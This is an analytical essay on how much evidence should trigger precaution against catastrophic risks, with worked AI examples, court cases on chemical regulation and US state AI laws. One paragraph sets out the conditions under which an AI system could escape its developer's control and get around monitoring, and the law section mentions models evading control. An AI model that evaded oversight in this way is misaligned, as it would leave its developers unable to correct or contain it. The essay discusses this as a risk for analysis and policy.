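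More specific arguments can pass these tests. Suppose a developer plans to release, without safeguards, a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen able to start a pandemic. Some people might want to make one and lack only the skill, which the model would supply. They would still lack it if the developer withheld the model, so the argument passes the test of alternative causes. It would fail if an equally able model were already free to download. Under the test of alternative effects, the model might also help vaccine researchers. But the developer could give them restricted access, so most of that benefit does not depend on releasing the model to everyone. The argument is therefore a reason to oppose unrestricted release, but not a reason to oppose developing advanced AI.

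Suppose a different model could design a vaccine within days of a new virus appearing. If design causes most of the delay in producing vaccines, the model could save people whom existing methods would not save in time. If trials and manufacturing cause most of the delay, faster design changes little, and the argument fails the test of alternative causes. If the model could also design a more dangerous virus, the argument supports building it only with restrictions on who can use it. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports building that tool and does not show that companies should build the most capable general systems as fast as they can.

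An AI system that escaped its developer's control could cause a catastrophe only if it had aims the developer did not intend, the ability to get around monitoring, and access to something dangerous. Ordinary software has no such aims, so this harm is specific to AI. The main opposing possibility is that a highly independent system would do a lot of good, but a system that its developer could reliably monitor might do much of the same good. The possibility of escape is therefore a reason not to give highly independent systems dangerous access before anyone can monitor them reliably, and the strength of that reason depends on the evidence for each of the three conditions.

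When someone claims that a catastrophe is possible without describing how it would happen, any opposite story is just as credible. Once they describe a mechanism, an opposite story needs steps that are at least as credible, and "releasing the model might somehow deter bioterrorists" includes no steps. Describing the mechanism also shows where a narrower precaution could interrupt it.

Extra detail often makes a story sound more convincing while adding steps that could fail. According to Hansson, the tests only remove untenable arguments, so that people can examine the remaining ones properly. Testing only the most familiar scenarios is also a mistake. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh suspects that many people in AI safety debates think too narrowly about the mechanisms that could lead to an existential threat.

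### The price of precaution

When an argument for precaution holds up, people still have to decide how much precaution to take. The Swedish philosopher Christian Munthe uses the term "price of precaution" for all the downsides of a precaution, including lost opportunities and new risks. In *The Black Hole Challenge* (2019), he gives the example of a farming technology that would reduce pesticide use but has uncertain ecological effects. If regulators delay it for further study, farmers will go on using the extra pesticide in the meantime.

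There is no obvious upper limit to the resources that could be spent on precautions against threats to human survival. The possible loss is so great that one more study or safeguard always seems worthwhile, until no resources are left. Munthe says the same reasoning implies that people should attend mass in case hell exists.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about existential risks, replied that these risks are much better supported than religious doctrines, and that he was asking only for moderate efforts. Munthe answers that any minimum standard of evidence needs its own justification, and that Häggström has not explained why the efforts should stay moderate. Häggström seems right that the quality of the evidence matters. We know that large meteorites have hit the Earth, and nobody has comparable evidence of hell. But knowing this is not enough to decide when to stop spending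 money on meteorites. Munthe suggests, more practically, deciding in advance when a precautionary effort will end, even if the exact point is somewhat arbitrary. He thinks that people otherwise either never start such large projects or never finish them.

Precaution can also create extreme risks. In *The Price of Precaution*, Munthe (2015) names AI, medical technology and synthetic biology among the technologies that people may need in order to prevent extreme harm, so halting or restricting them could be extremely dangerous. He also lists AI as a possible threat to civilisation.

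The claim that we may need AI to prevent a disaster is itself a mere possibility argument, so it has to pass the same tests. Delaying the vaccine model by six months would add a serious risk if a pandemic could begin in that time and no other method could produce a vaccine as quickly. The developer could reduce that risk by giving vaccine researchers early access while it finishes the safeguards for everyone else.

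## How much evidence should be enough to trigger precaution?

People who can put a price on a precaution can calculate how probable a catastrophe must be before the precaution is worth paying for. Suppose the precaution costs C, the catastrophe would cause a loss of L, and the precaution removes a share r of the risk. If the catastrophe has probability p without the precaution, the precaution prevents an average loss of r × p × L. It pays when this is more than C, so p has to be greater than

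p* = C / (rL).

For the company whose new AI model might be able to carry out a very damaging cyberattack, suppose stronger safeguards would cost $50 million, including the cost of delay, and would halve the chance of an attack that would do $100 billion of damage. The break-even probability is then p* = $50 million / (0.5 × $100 billion) = 0.001. The safeguards are worth their cost if the chance of an attack without them is above one in a thousand, so the company can have good reason to pay for them even if it thinks an attack is very unlikely.

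Here p is the chance that the attack happens, which is lower than the chance that the model is capable of it. If there is a 5% chance that someone would use the ability in this way, then a 2% chance that the model has it is enough to reach p*.

| Change to the example | p* |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001 (1 in 1,000) |
| The safeguards cost $500 million | 0.01 (1 in 100) |
| The safeguards remove only a tenth of the risk | 0.005 (1 in 200) |
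| The attack would do $1 trillion of damage | 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) |
| The company counts only the $1 billion it would have to pay itself | 0.1 (1 in 10) |

The last row matters a lot in practice because most of the damage from a catastrophe falls on people outside the company. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore require far more evidence before taking precautions than the public would want it to.

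Precautions can also cause harm. If the safeguards add a probability q of another disaster that would cost M, the company has to add qM to the cost of the safeguards. If q is 1 in 2,000 and M is $100 billion, that adds $50 million, and p* doubles to 0.002.

### When the numbers are unreliable

The calculation works best for hazards with a long record. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, thinks most people would accept some form of expected value if the probabilities came from long-run frequencies or accurate models. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the probabilities usually come from experts' guesses. Suppose one expert puts the chance of the cyberattack at 1 in 100, another puts it at 1 in 100,000, and the company trusts them equally. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, so the safeguards are worth buying. The geometric mean (the square root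 of the two numbers multiplied together) is about 1 in 3,200, so the safeguards aren't worth buying. The decision then depends on which average the company uses, a choice that has nothing to do with cyberattacks.

The formula is still useful if all the reasonable estimates fall on the same side of p*. Rough comparisons can help too. In Stefánsson's example, a planner might judge that solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) would reduce the chance of a climate catastrophe by more than it would increase the chance of some unforeseen disaster, without being able to put a number on either change. Stefánsson thinks it would be unreasonable to ignore that judgement.

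A different problem is that very large losses make p* too small to use. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and each life is valued at $10 million, then L is $80 quadrillion and p* for the same safeguards is about 1 in 800 million. Nobody can tell whether the probability of a new hazard is above or below that. If the loss is infinite, p* is zero, so any nonzero probability justifies the safeguards, which is the same problem as in Pascal's wager.

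### Ignoring the smallest risks

Another approach is to set a probability below which people ignore a risk. This is called a de minimis threshold, after a legal maxim that courts should not concern themselves with trifles. According to Carter and Peterson, the US Food and Drug Administration applied the idea to risk in the 1980s, because many substances can in principle cause cancer but some are extremely unlikely to do so in the amounts people consume.

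Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, use such a threshold to answer critics who call precaution absolutist. They imagine a food colouring with a lifetime cancer risk of one in ten billion billion. Food would look almost as tasty without it, so anyone who took precautions against every possible cancer would have to ban it. Sandin and colleagues reply that a precautionary rule can specify how much scientific evidence it requires, ignore probabilities below a certain level, or do both. Regulators would only have to know whether the probability was below that level, so they wouldn't need a full estimate. Sandin and colleagues leave open what the level should be, but expect supporters of precaution to choose a lower one than other people would.

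Peterson considered in 2002 how to set it. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, go through the proposals he rejected:

- A specific number, such as one in a million, is arbitrary. Nobody can explain why a risk just above it deserves attention and a risk just below it doesn't.
- The natural level of the same kind of risk is no better, because some natural risks are serious (radon gas is one) and some risks do not occur naturally at all.
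- Ignoring risks whose effects nobody could detect makes the answer depend on irrelevant facts. Suppose three substances each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point. If almost nobody would otherwise die in that way, investigators can identify the victims. If 10% of people would, the extra deaths disappear into random variation, although the substance kills just as many.

Peterson settled on a vague limit for negligible risks. He thought that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion was clearly negligible, just as people can recognise clear cases of baldness without being able to say exactly how few hairs make someone bald. Lundgren and Stefánsson object that whether a risk is negligible depends on how many people face it. In an imaginary world of 10<sup>20</sup> people, a one-in-a-trillion risk of death would kill about 100 million.

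The same problem arises with ordinary numbers. Suppose a chemical gives everyone exposed to it a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and 1,000 towns of 10,000 people each decide whether to allow it. Each town has about a 1% chance of a single death and might reasonably ignore that, but together the towns should expect ten deaths. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that a de minimis threshold would have to account for the whole population and every other risk those people will face, now and later, and that no regulator can calculate this. They also point out that a tiny risk can be worth removing if removing it costs almost nothing. If two playground paints are identical except that one has a minute chance of causing cancer, people should buy the other one.

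Dividing a hazard by its causes, like dividing it by town, can put each part below the threshold for precaution. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, tries to solve this by replacing probability with abnormality. On his view, people may ignore an outcome if it would need a special enough explanation, as a very late bus does and a losing poker hand does not. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, explain the appeal of this view with one of Smith's examples. Suppose people ignore risks below 1 in 15,000, and a house has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing each of two types of asbestos. They would ignore each type but not the total risk, which is 1 in 10,000. Using abnormality avoids this problem because finding at least one type is no more normal than finding the more normal of the two.

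But abnormality seems a poor guide for catastrophes. Extreme levels of radon are more abnormal than moderate ones, and deadlier, so a threshold based on abnormality could let people ignore the worst cases first. Smith answers these objections in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* and suggests ways to modify the theory.

### When the precaution is dangerous too

Manson objects that the catastrophe principle can both require and forbid the same measure. This objection also applies to rules that require some scientific evidence. There may be some evidence that the new AI model could attack a power grid, and some that delaying it would deprive grid operators of a tool for finding weaknesses before an attacker does.

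Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, uses this problem to argue against fixed evidential thresholds. A threshold excludes far-fetched dangers on both sides, but the contradiction returns whenever the harms of a precaution and the harms it is meant to prevent both meet the threshold. Per Sandin had suggested judging a precaution only against the danger it is intended to prevent. On this view, antibiotic resistance would not count against prescribing antibiotics before surgery, because the doctor is guarding against infection. Steel replies that there is no good reason to ignore a serious and plausible side effect.

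Steel's alternative is to adjust the evidence condition, the damage condition and the remedy to the case, under two constraints that he together calls proportionality. Consistency requires that the version of the rule that justifies a precaution not also count against it. Efficiency requires choosing the cheapest precaution that meets the consistency constraint. According to *Unifying ‘the’ Precautionary Principle?*, Steel starts by choosing a safety target, such as preventing any attack that cuts off power to a whole region. He then looks for the least demanding evidence condition that gives a consistent rule.

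In the grid example, the standard "nobody has ruled it out" is too weak, because both the attack and the harm from delay meet it. The standard "testers have seen a closely related ability" might fit only the attack, and would then justify the safeguards. If there is equally good evidence that delay would be disastrous, the company should look for a different precaution, such as giving grid operators the model first and everyone else later. If nobody can find a consistent version of the principle, it does not justify acting.

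On this account, how much evidence a precaution needs depends on its side effects as well as on the catastrophe. That seems right, and it explains why a harmless precaution needs so little evidence. But Steel's method is rather coarse. Two dangers can both meet the standard of "some evidence" when one is a hundred times more likely than the other. People who know that one is much more likely should compare the two directly rather than raise the standard for both. Opponents of a precaution could also exploit the method by producing weak evidence that the precaution might do harm.

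### Two puzzles about the evidence condition

Carter and Peterson ask whether the required evidence should depend on how bad the harm would be. If it doesn't, acting against a reactor that might kill ten people takes the same evidence as acting against one that might kill ten billion, which is absurd. Making it depend on severity means somebody has to decide how bad the harm is, and people disagree about that. An environmental regulator may consider the extinction of an Alaskan salmon species a grave loss, while a construction company may not. Lowering the standard whenever anyone considers a harm severe would lead to precautions against nearly everything. Averaging everyone's opinions doesn't work, they argue, because interest groups give much the same ratings whatever the real damage is.

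Steglich-Petersen, in *The epistemology of the precautionary principle*, replies that any rule that weighs costs and benefits requires someone to settle whose interests count, and that ordinary politics does this. He argues that once people agree on the costs, they need no further agreement to set the standard of evidence. Carter and Peterson respond that this misses the point. They argue that a rule to give any surplus to the neediest can be clear even if people disagree about who is needy, but nobody can fully state a precautionary rule without saying whose view of severity sets the evidence condition.

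Steglich-Petersen has the better argument about catastrophes. People will have the same disagreement over what value to give L in the formula for p*, but the formula is still a complete rule. People with different interests may never agree on how to rate harm to a salmon species, but very few would give ten deaths and ten billion deaths the same rating.

The second puzzle concerns confidence in the estimate. Suppose scientists estimate that a substance has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing cancer, but there is only a 1% chance that their estimate is correct. Multiplying the two numbers gives a risk of one in 100 billion, so the substance looks safer because the scientists are less sure. Someone could instead multiply 1% by the estimated chance that the substance is safe, which gives about a 1% chance of safety and makes the substance look very dangerous. Carter and Peterson see no principled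 reason to prefer the second calculation.

They also reject setting two separate thresholds, one for probability and one for confidence. Suppose a regulator ignores risks below one in a million if scientists are at least 95% sure of the estimate. It would then ignore a risk estimated at just under one in a million with 95.1% confidence, but act on a risk estimated at one in a trillion with 94.9% confidence.

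Steglich-Petersen defends calculating the chance of safety because many versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, who must show that it is safe. He admits that doubt about an estimate does not by itself make a danger more likely. Someone in Baltimore who reads a forecast of an 80% chance of thunderstorms, and then suspects that it was for Chicago, has no reason to expect more storms or fewer. His solution therefore relies on assuming danger until someone shows otherwise, which he thinks is what a reversed burden of proof involves. Carter and Peterson answer that the burden of proof determines who has to supply the evidence, but not how to combine two probabilities.

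They are right about that, but the puzzle arises mostly because both calculations leave out how dangerous the substance would be if the estimate is wrong. The first assumes it would be harmless, and the second assumes it would certainly be harmful. If the chance of harm in that case is one in a thousand, the overall risk is very close to one in a thousand, whether people calculate the chance of harm or the chance of safety. That figure may be hard to get, but it is needed wherever the burden of proof is placed.

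### Many small risks

Most people who favour precaution accept some trade-offs. Stefánsson's example is AI research, which most people support for benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and better medical diagnoses, even if they know scholars have warned of catastrophic risks. Supporters of precaution also want to ignore very small risks, or very small differences in risk. Stefánsson proves that these attitudes conflict with principles he thinks any good rule for choosing policies should satisfy. He considers two versions of the precautionary principle.

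Under the first, people should choose the option that is less likely to cause a catastrophe if the difference in likelihood is big enough. He combines this with three assumptions:

- A large enough gain in ordinary benefits can make up for some small increase in the likelihood of a catastrophe.
- Enough small increases add up to a big one.
- If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

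Suppose there is a series of a hundred policies, each of which adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe to the one before and brings a large benefit. Each step is acceptable, so if "at least as good as" is transitive, the last policy is at least as good as having no policy. But the last policy carries an extra risk of 1 in 1,000. If that increase is large enough to trigger the precautionary principle, the principle requires people to reject the last policy.

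Under the second version, people should choose an option whose risk is below a fixed level over one whose risk is above it. This avoids the first contradiction but leads to another. Stefánsson assumes that if one option is at least as good as another in every separate part, and the parts do not affect each other, then it is at least as good overall. A regulator might approve each of fifty farm chemicals because its risk is below the level, although their combined risk is above it. To avoid this, the regulator would have to assess together every chemical that anyone will ever propose.

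Stefánsson's argument strengthens one that Peterson published in 2006, which assumed that benefits could exactly balance an increase in catastrophic risk. Steel objected that people with only rough categories of evidence cannot find an exact balance. Stefánsson needs only a benefit that is at least large enough to offset the increase. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, also disputed Peterson's argument and doubted that supporters of precaution have to accept such trade-offs.

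His proof does not apply to principles that only exclude certain excuses for inaction, as the Rio Declaration does, or that guide what people believe or how they set up a decision. It also doesn't apply when people know too little to compare likelihoods, though Stefánsson thinks that almost never happens. The proof doesn't rule out a rule that allows no trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary benefits, but people who followed that rule would have to give up any benefit, however large, to avoid the smallest increase in risk. It doesn't rule out the expected-cost rule either, because that rule adds up every risk, including small ones, but many supporters of precaution wanted an alternative to it. Steel accepts the proof and takes it to show which standard principles of decision theory he has to reject.

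The most useful lesson for regulators is that judging activities one at a time can let the total risk grow without anyone deciding that it should. An AI developer that compares each new model only with the previous one could make this mistake. Regulators could instead set a limit on the total added risk and count each activity against it. Whether a new chemical is approved would then depend partly on what the regulator approved earlier. This violates Stefánsson's condition about separate parts, but the limit still seems worthwhile.

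### Dangers too implausible to count

Even a rule that adds up small risks must exclude invented ones. In 2020 Hansson argued that a suspected danger should trigger precaution only if it has specific scientific support. At a minimum, the danger should be more plausible than rival suppositions that would call for different action.

One of his examples is the claim that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism. Scientists can't prove with absolute certainty that the vaccine never contributes to autism in any child, but they can't prove this about skipping ropes or strawberries either. The idea that the vaccine protects against autism is no less plausible, and well-conducted studies have found no connection between the two.

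He contrasts this with an imaginary baby cream that contains certain nanoparticles. Pigs that ate the same particles developed liver cancer. There is no sign that the particles pass through healthy skin, but nobody has tested damaged or infected skin. Nobody has shown that the cream is dangerous, but it is reasonable to remove the particles until more is known.

Hansson's minimum resembles his earlier tests for mere possibility arguments, and it has the advantage that nobody needs to choose a number. But it doesn't specify how much stronger than the minimum the evidence should be before people make large sacrifices. A danger can also lack specific support because nobody has looked for any, so falling below the minimum is a reason not to impose restrictions, but not always a reason to stop looking.

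### Matching the response to the evidence

Asking for a single threshold makes the problem unnecessarily hard, because people can usually choose among several responses. The table uses the $100 billion cyberattack again, with invented costs.

| Response | Cost | Share of risk removed | Better than doing nothing if p is above | Better than the previous response if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
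| Watch for suspicious use | $1 million | 5% | 0.02% | – |
| Also limit early access to vetted users | $10 million | 20% | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| Add the stronger safeguards | $50 million | 50% | 0.1% | 0.13% |
| Withhold the model | $2 billion | 100% | 2% | 3.9% |

Evidence too weak to justify withholding the model can still justify monitoring. The last column is for choosing between responses. At a probability of 3%, withholding the model is better than doing nothing, but the stronger safeguards are better still, because withholding the model would cost another $1.95 billion to remove the half of the risk that the safeguards leave.

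Even weaker evidence can justify further study. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has the dangerous ability, and a 5% chance of a catastrophic attack if it does. The overall probability is 0.05%, which is too low to justify the $50 million safeguards. Now suppose a test could settle whether the model has the ability. In 99 cases out of 100, the company would find nothing and skip the safeguards. In the remaining case, it would add them and prevent an average loss of $2.5 billion. If the safeguards are the only other precaution available, the test is worth up to $24.5 million, or about $12 million if it would miss the ability half the time. This supports Randall's view that a remedy likely to produce more evidence needs less evidence to justify it. But the study has to finish before the company makes its decision, and at least one possible result has to be able to change that decision.

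In 1974 eleven researchers asked their colleagues to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, because the results might be hazardous. The researchers used the pause to study the dangers. At a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, they concluded that the dangers were manageable and resumed the work with safeguards. Twenty years and millions of experiments later, the technology had caused no documented harm to public health.

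The pause disrupted little research because it was short and covered only some experiments. Hansson, who describes it, adds that European law on genetically modified organisms still reflects the uncertainties of the 1970s. Even an easily reversible precaution may therefore last for decades if nobody is responsible for reviewing it. Whoever imposes one on weak evidence should also set a review date and decide what findings would lead them to tighten or remove it.

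## What thresholds have courts, regulators and legislators set?

Legislators rarely write an evidential threshold as a number. They use phrases such as "may present", "significant risk" or "foreseeable", and courts later decide how much evidence each phrase requires. Because the wording differs, the same evidence can allow one regulator to ban a product and another only to order tests of it.

### A ban on antibiotics in animal feed

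Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* rules out only "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for delay. A government can still wait because a measure costs too much, or because the evidence is very weak rather than merely uncertain. The principle also applies only where there are "threats" of damage, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to establish a threat.

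The European Union's Court of First Instance faced that question in 2002, in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99). For years farmers had added low doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. Many scientists warned that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and the resistance could spread to people, so related drugs would stop working against dangerous diseases. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned four of these antibiotics, although nobody had proved the link. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. The EU's scientific committee had found insufficient evidence that virginiamycin was a risk and had not advised withdrawing it.

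Pfizer challenged the Council's ban on antibiotic additives, arguing that the Council was unrealistically trying to reach "zero risk", but the court upheld the ban. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), authorities can't act on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. There has to be some probability of harm, and authorities must first assess the risk as thoroughly as the urgency allows, but they don't have to wait until the danger is fully apparent.

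The court upheld the ban. It held that politicians may depart from their scientists' advice if they do so only to protect health and have carefully and impartially examined the evidence, including the scientists' reasoning. The Council had not consulted the committee at all about another of the drugs, bacitracin zinc, but the court accepted evidence about other antibiotics of the same class.

Like Hansson's demand for specific scientific support, this standard excludes a danger supported only by the fact that nobody can disprove it. It sets no minimum probability for the harm. The court left that to the authorities, who decide how much risk society should accept.

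### Benzene and "significant risk"

American law required much more in a dispute over benzene, a chemical in motor fuels and solvents. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1.

OSHA had little evidence about exposures as low as 10 parts per million. In a study of 594 workers at Dow Chemical, three people exposed to no more than 2 to 9 parts per million had died of leukaemia, when 0.2 deaths would have been expected. But those three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals, and none of the workers with much higher exposures had died of leukaemia. OSHA relied mainly on a general policy for carcinogens. It assumed that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and set the limit at the lowest level companies could feasibly achieve.

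In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with a lower court that the new limit was invalid. Justice John Paul Stevens's lead opinion, which two other justices joined in full and a third joined in most parts, required OSHA to show that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million was "at least more likely than not" to present a significant risk. This standard applied to whether the risk was significant, not to whether a worker would fall ill, and a fairly small chance of death could be significant. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes. OSHA had to choose a threshold between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million.

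The opinion rejected OSHA's assumption because thousands of substances in American workplaces were known or suspected to cause cancer, and if suspicion alone justified the lowest feasible limit, OSHA could impose enormous costs for little benefit. OSHA estimated that the benzene rule would require about $266 million of investment and reduce exposure for 35,000 workers.

OSHA had also rejected an industry witness's estimate that might have helped its case. The witness estimated that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career that would be at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is half the risk in Stevens's second example. In 1987 OSHA reissued the limit of 1 part per million, this time with numerical estimates of the risk. If those estimates were roughly right, the higher evidential threshold left some workers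 exposed to a serious hazard for nine more years.

### When suspicion is enough to order tests

In the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, Congress set a lower threshold for ordering tests of a chemical than for restricting it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict a chemical that "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk. It had to order manufacturers to test a chemical that "may present" such a risk, if existing data were insufficient and testing was necessary to supply the missing data.

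The D.C. Circuit settled what "may" required in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988). The case concerned 2-ethylhexanoic acid (EHA), a liquid that factories use up completely in making other chemicals, so none reaches consumers. About 400 workers handled 20 to 25 million pounds of it a year. Animal studies suggested that EHA could damage the liver and cause fetal malformations, and structurally similar chemicals had caused cancer in animals.

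The manufacturers replied that their workers wore gloves, and paid for a survey to support this claim. The EPA answered that no federal rule required gloves, that practices varied, and that accidental spills might still occasionally expose someone. It ordered three animal studies, covering organ damage, harm to the fetus, and how the body takes up and processes the chemical.

The manufacturers argued that the EPA first had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. The court required only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that some exposure occurred and that EHA was toxic enough at that level to pose an unreasonable risk. The EPA could infer exposure from how companies made and used the chemical, without documenting any case of it. Even rare exposure could count, since one dose might harm a fetus.

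A congressional report explained that the threshold was lower because, if the EPA could already show that a chemical was dangerous, it should be regulating the chemical rather than asking for more tests. The report also ruled out action based on "mere conjecture or speculation", such as a finding that a chemical "may or may not" cause a risk, so an argument that harm is merely possible is not enough even to require a study.

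Another appeals court had reached a similar result that year. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ausimont U.S.A., Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), it upheld an order to test a group of fluorine compounds, although there was too little evidence about toxicity and exposure to justify regulating them. The D.C. Circuit quotes that court as requiring the EPA to show "not fact, but doubt and uncertainty", and as forbidding tests based on "little more than scientific curiosity".

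### Why tests need less evidence than limits

In these American cases, regulators needed much less evidence to order a study than to impose a limit. Randall's view would suggest this difference, since a study usually costs less and can show whether a limit is needed. The lower threshold for studies also removes a perverse incentive, because if regulators could order tests only after proving a danger, a manufacturer could protect its product by never studying it.

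Even in the benzene opinion, Stevens noted that OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less than the limit, and could lower the limit if the results showed that it was too high. A few years later, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, the Secretary of Labor found insufficient evidence that dust in cottonseed oil mills posed a significant risk and that lower exposure limits would substantially reduce it. The medical experts nevertheless unanimously recommended health checks for the workers, partly to collect the evidence needed to measure the risk.

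The antibiotics ban fits less well. The Council banned virginiamycin on evidence that its own scientific committee considered insufficient, and under the American statutes the same evidence might have justified only tests. This may be partly because feed additives needed official authorisation to be sold in the EU, so the Council was withdrawing a permission. The ban also placed only a modest burden on farmers, who could still raise animals without the drug, though more slowly.

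A low threshold for testing doesn't guarantee quick answers. Government scientists first gave the chemical EHA priority for testing in May 1984, and the last results arrived in June 1988. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews in 1979. In 2016 Congress let the EPA order tests it needs for a risk evaluation without first finding that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk.

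The standards would have different consequences for the company whose new model might be able to carry out a very damaging cyberattack. Suppose its testers have not seen it carry out such an attack, but it finds unknown flaws in ordinary software. None of these standards governs AI models, so the last column is only a rough analogy.

| Standard | What somebody has to show | Likely result for the AI model |
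|---|---|---|
| Rio, "lack of full scientific certainty" | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | Lack of proof is no excuse for delaying affordable safeguards |
| EHA, "more-than-theoretical basis" | Facts that take the suspicion beyond speculation | A regulator could order harder tests |
| Pfizer, no purely hypothetical risk | Some probability of harm, after a scientific assessment | A regulator could perhaps block release, if it explained why the null results did not reassure it |
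| Benzene, "significant risk" | That the risk is more likely than not to be significant | Probably no lasting restriction until someone estimates the risk |

### What "possibly carcinogenic" means

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, grades evidence instead of setting one threshold. Its groups reflect how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes. Processed meat and tobacco smoke are both in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", although smoking kills far more people.

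Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic", is the closest to a "might" claim. Under the rules that IARC adopted in 2019, an agent generally belongs there if it meets one of these conditions:

- there is limited evidence that it causes cancer in people;
- there is sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in laboratory animals;
- there is strong evidence that it has key characteristics of known carcinogens, such as damaging DNA.

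An agent that meets two of these criteria can usually move up to Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic", if at least one of the two findings involves exposed people or human cells or tissues. "Possibly carcinogenic" therefore requires a positive finding. A substance that nobody has studied would go in Group 3, "not classifiable", even though nobody has ruled out that it causes cancer.

An IARC classification doesn't restrict anything by itself. In 2023 IARC put the sweetener aspartame in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic", because of limited evidence that it causes liver cancer. A separate committee of UN experts reviewed aspartame at the same time and left the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Journalists and the public often misread the Group 2B label as a warning about ordinary consumption.

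To conclude that the human evidence suggests a lack of carcinogenicity, IARC reviewers need several good studies that cover the full range of exposures and consistently find no link to cancer. The conclusion extends only to the cancers, exposures and follow-up periods in those studies, and IARC states that nobody can ever exclude a very small risk. IARC used to have a Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic", but only one substance, caprolactam, ever entered it, and IARC abolished the group in 2019. Agents with reassuring evidence now go in Group 3, and reviewers can add a sentence describing them as well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity.

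Group 3 therefore mixes substances that passed many good tests with substances that hardly anyone has tested. The added sentence distinguishes the two kinds, but people who see only the group number will miss it.

### A numerical cut-off at Yucca Mountain

The US government's rules for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada set a numerical threshold. Analysts predicting how the repository would behave over a very long time could have kept adding scenarios indefinitely, so the rules let them leave out any event with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in 10,000 years, or about 1 in 100 million per year. They could also leave out more likely events that would not significantly change the results.

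Experts estimated the chance that magma would break into the repository at about 1.7 in 100 million per year. This was close to the cut-off of 1 in 100 million but above it, so the Department of Energy had to model an eruption through the waste, even though the experts' range of uncertainty extended well below the cut-off. The department excluded a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the buried waste because it calculated that the probability was below the cut-off.

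Like other de minimis thresholds, this one gives results that depend heavily on how analysts divide up the possibilities. If they had counted summer and winter eruptions as separate events, each would have had a probability of about 0.85 in 100 million, and they could have ignored both.

The effect of a yearly cut-off also depends on the length of the period covered. In 2004 a federal court rejected the original 10,000-year limit on the safety standard, and the EPA extended the standard to a million years. The yearly cut-off stayed the same, so analysts may ignore an event that has almost a 1% chance of happening during that period.

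Geologists could date and count past eruptions around Yucca Mountain. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so whether an AI scenario fell below a cut-off of 1 in 100 million would depend mostly on how confident the analysts were.

### Which AI risks count in law

California was the first US state to pass a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident, according to another law firm, Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With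 a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a different category, "critical harm", which required at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

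The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that people can already get in similar form from sources other than such AI models, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Like Hansson's test of alternative causes, these exclusions remove harms that would be about as likely without the model.

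The definition states precisely how much harm counts but is vague about how much evidence is needed. The New York text defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material". "Material" could mean little more than the EPA's "more than theoretical". It could also mean what it does in American securities law, where the Supreme Court held in 1988 that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. On that reading, a very small chance of a catastrophe could be material because so many people might die.

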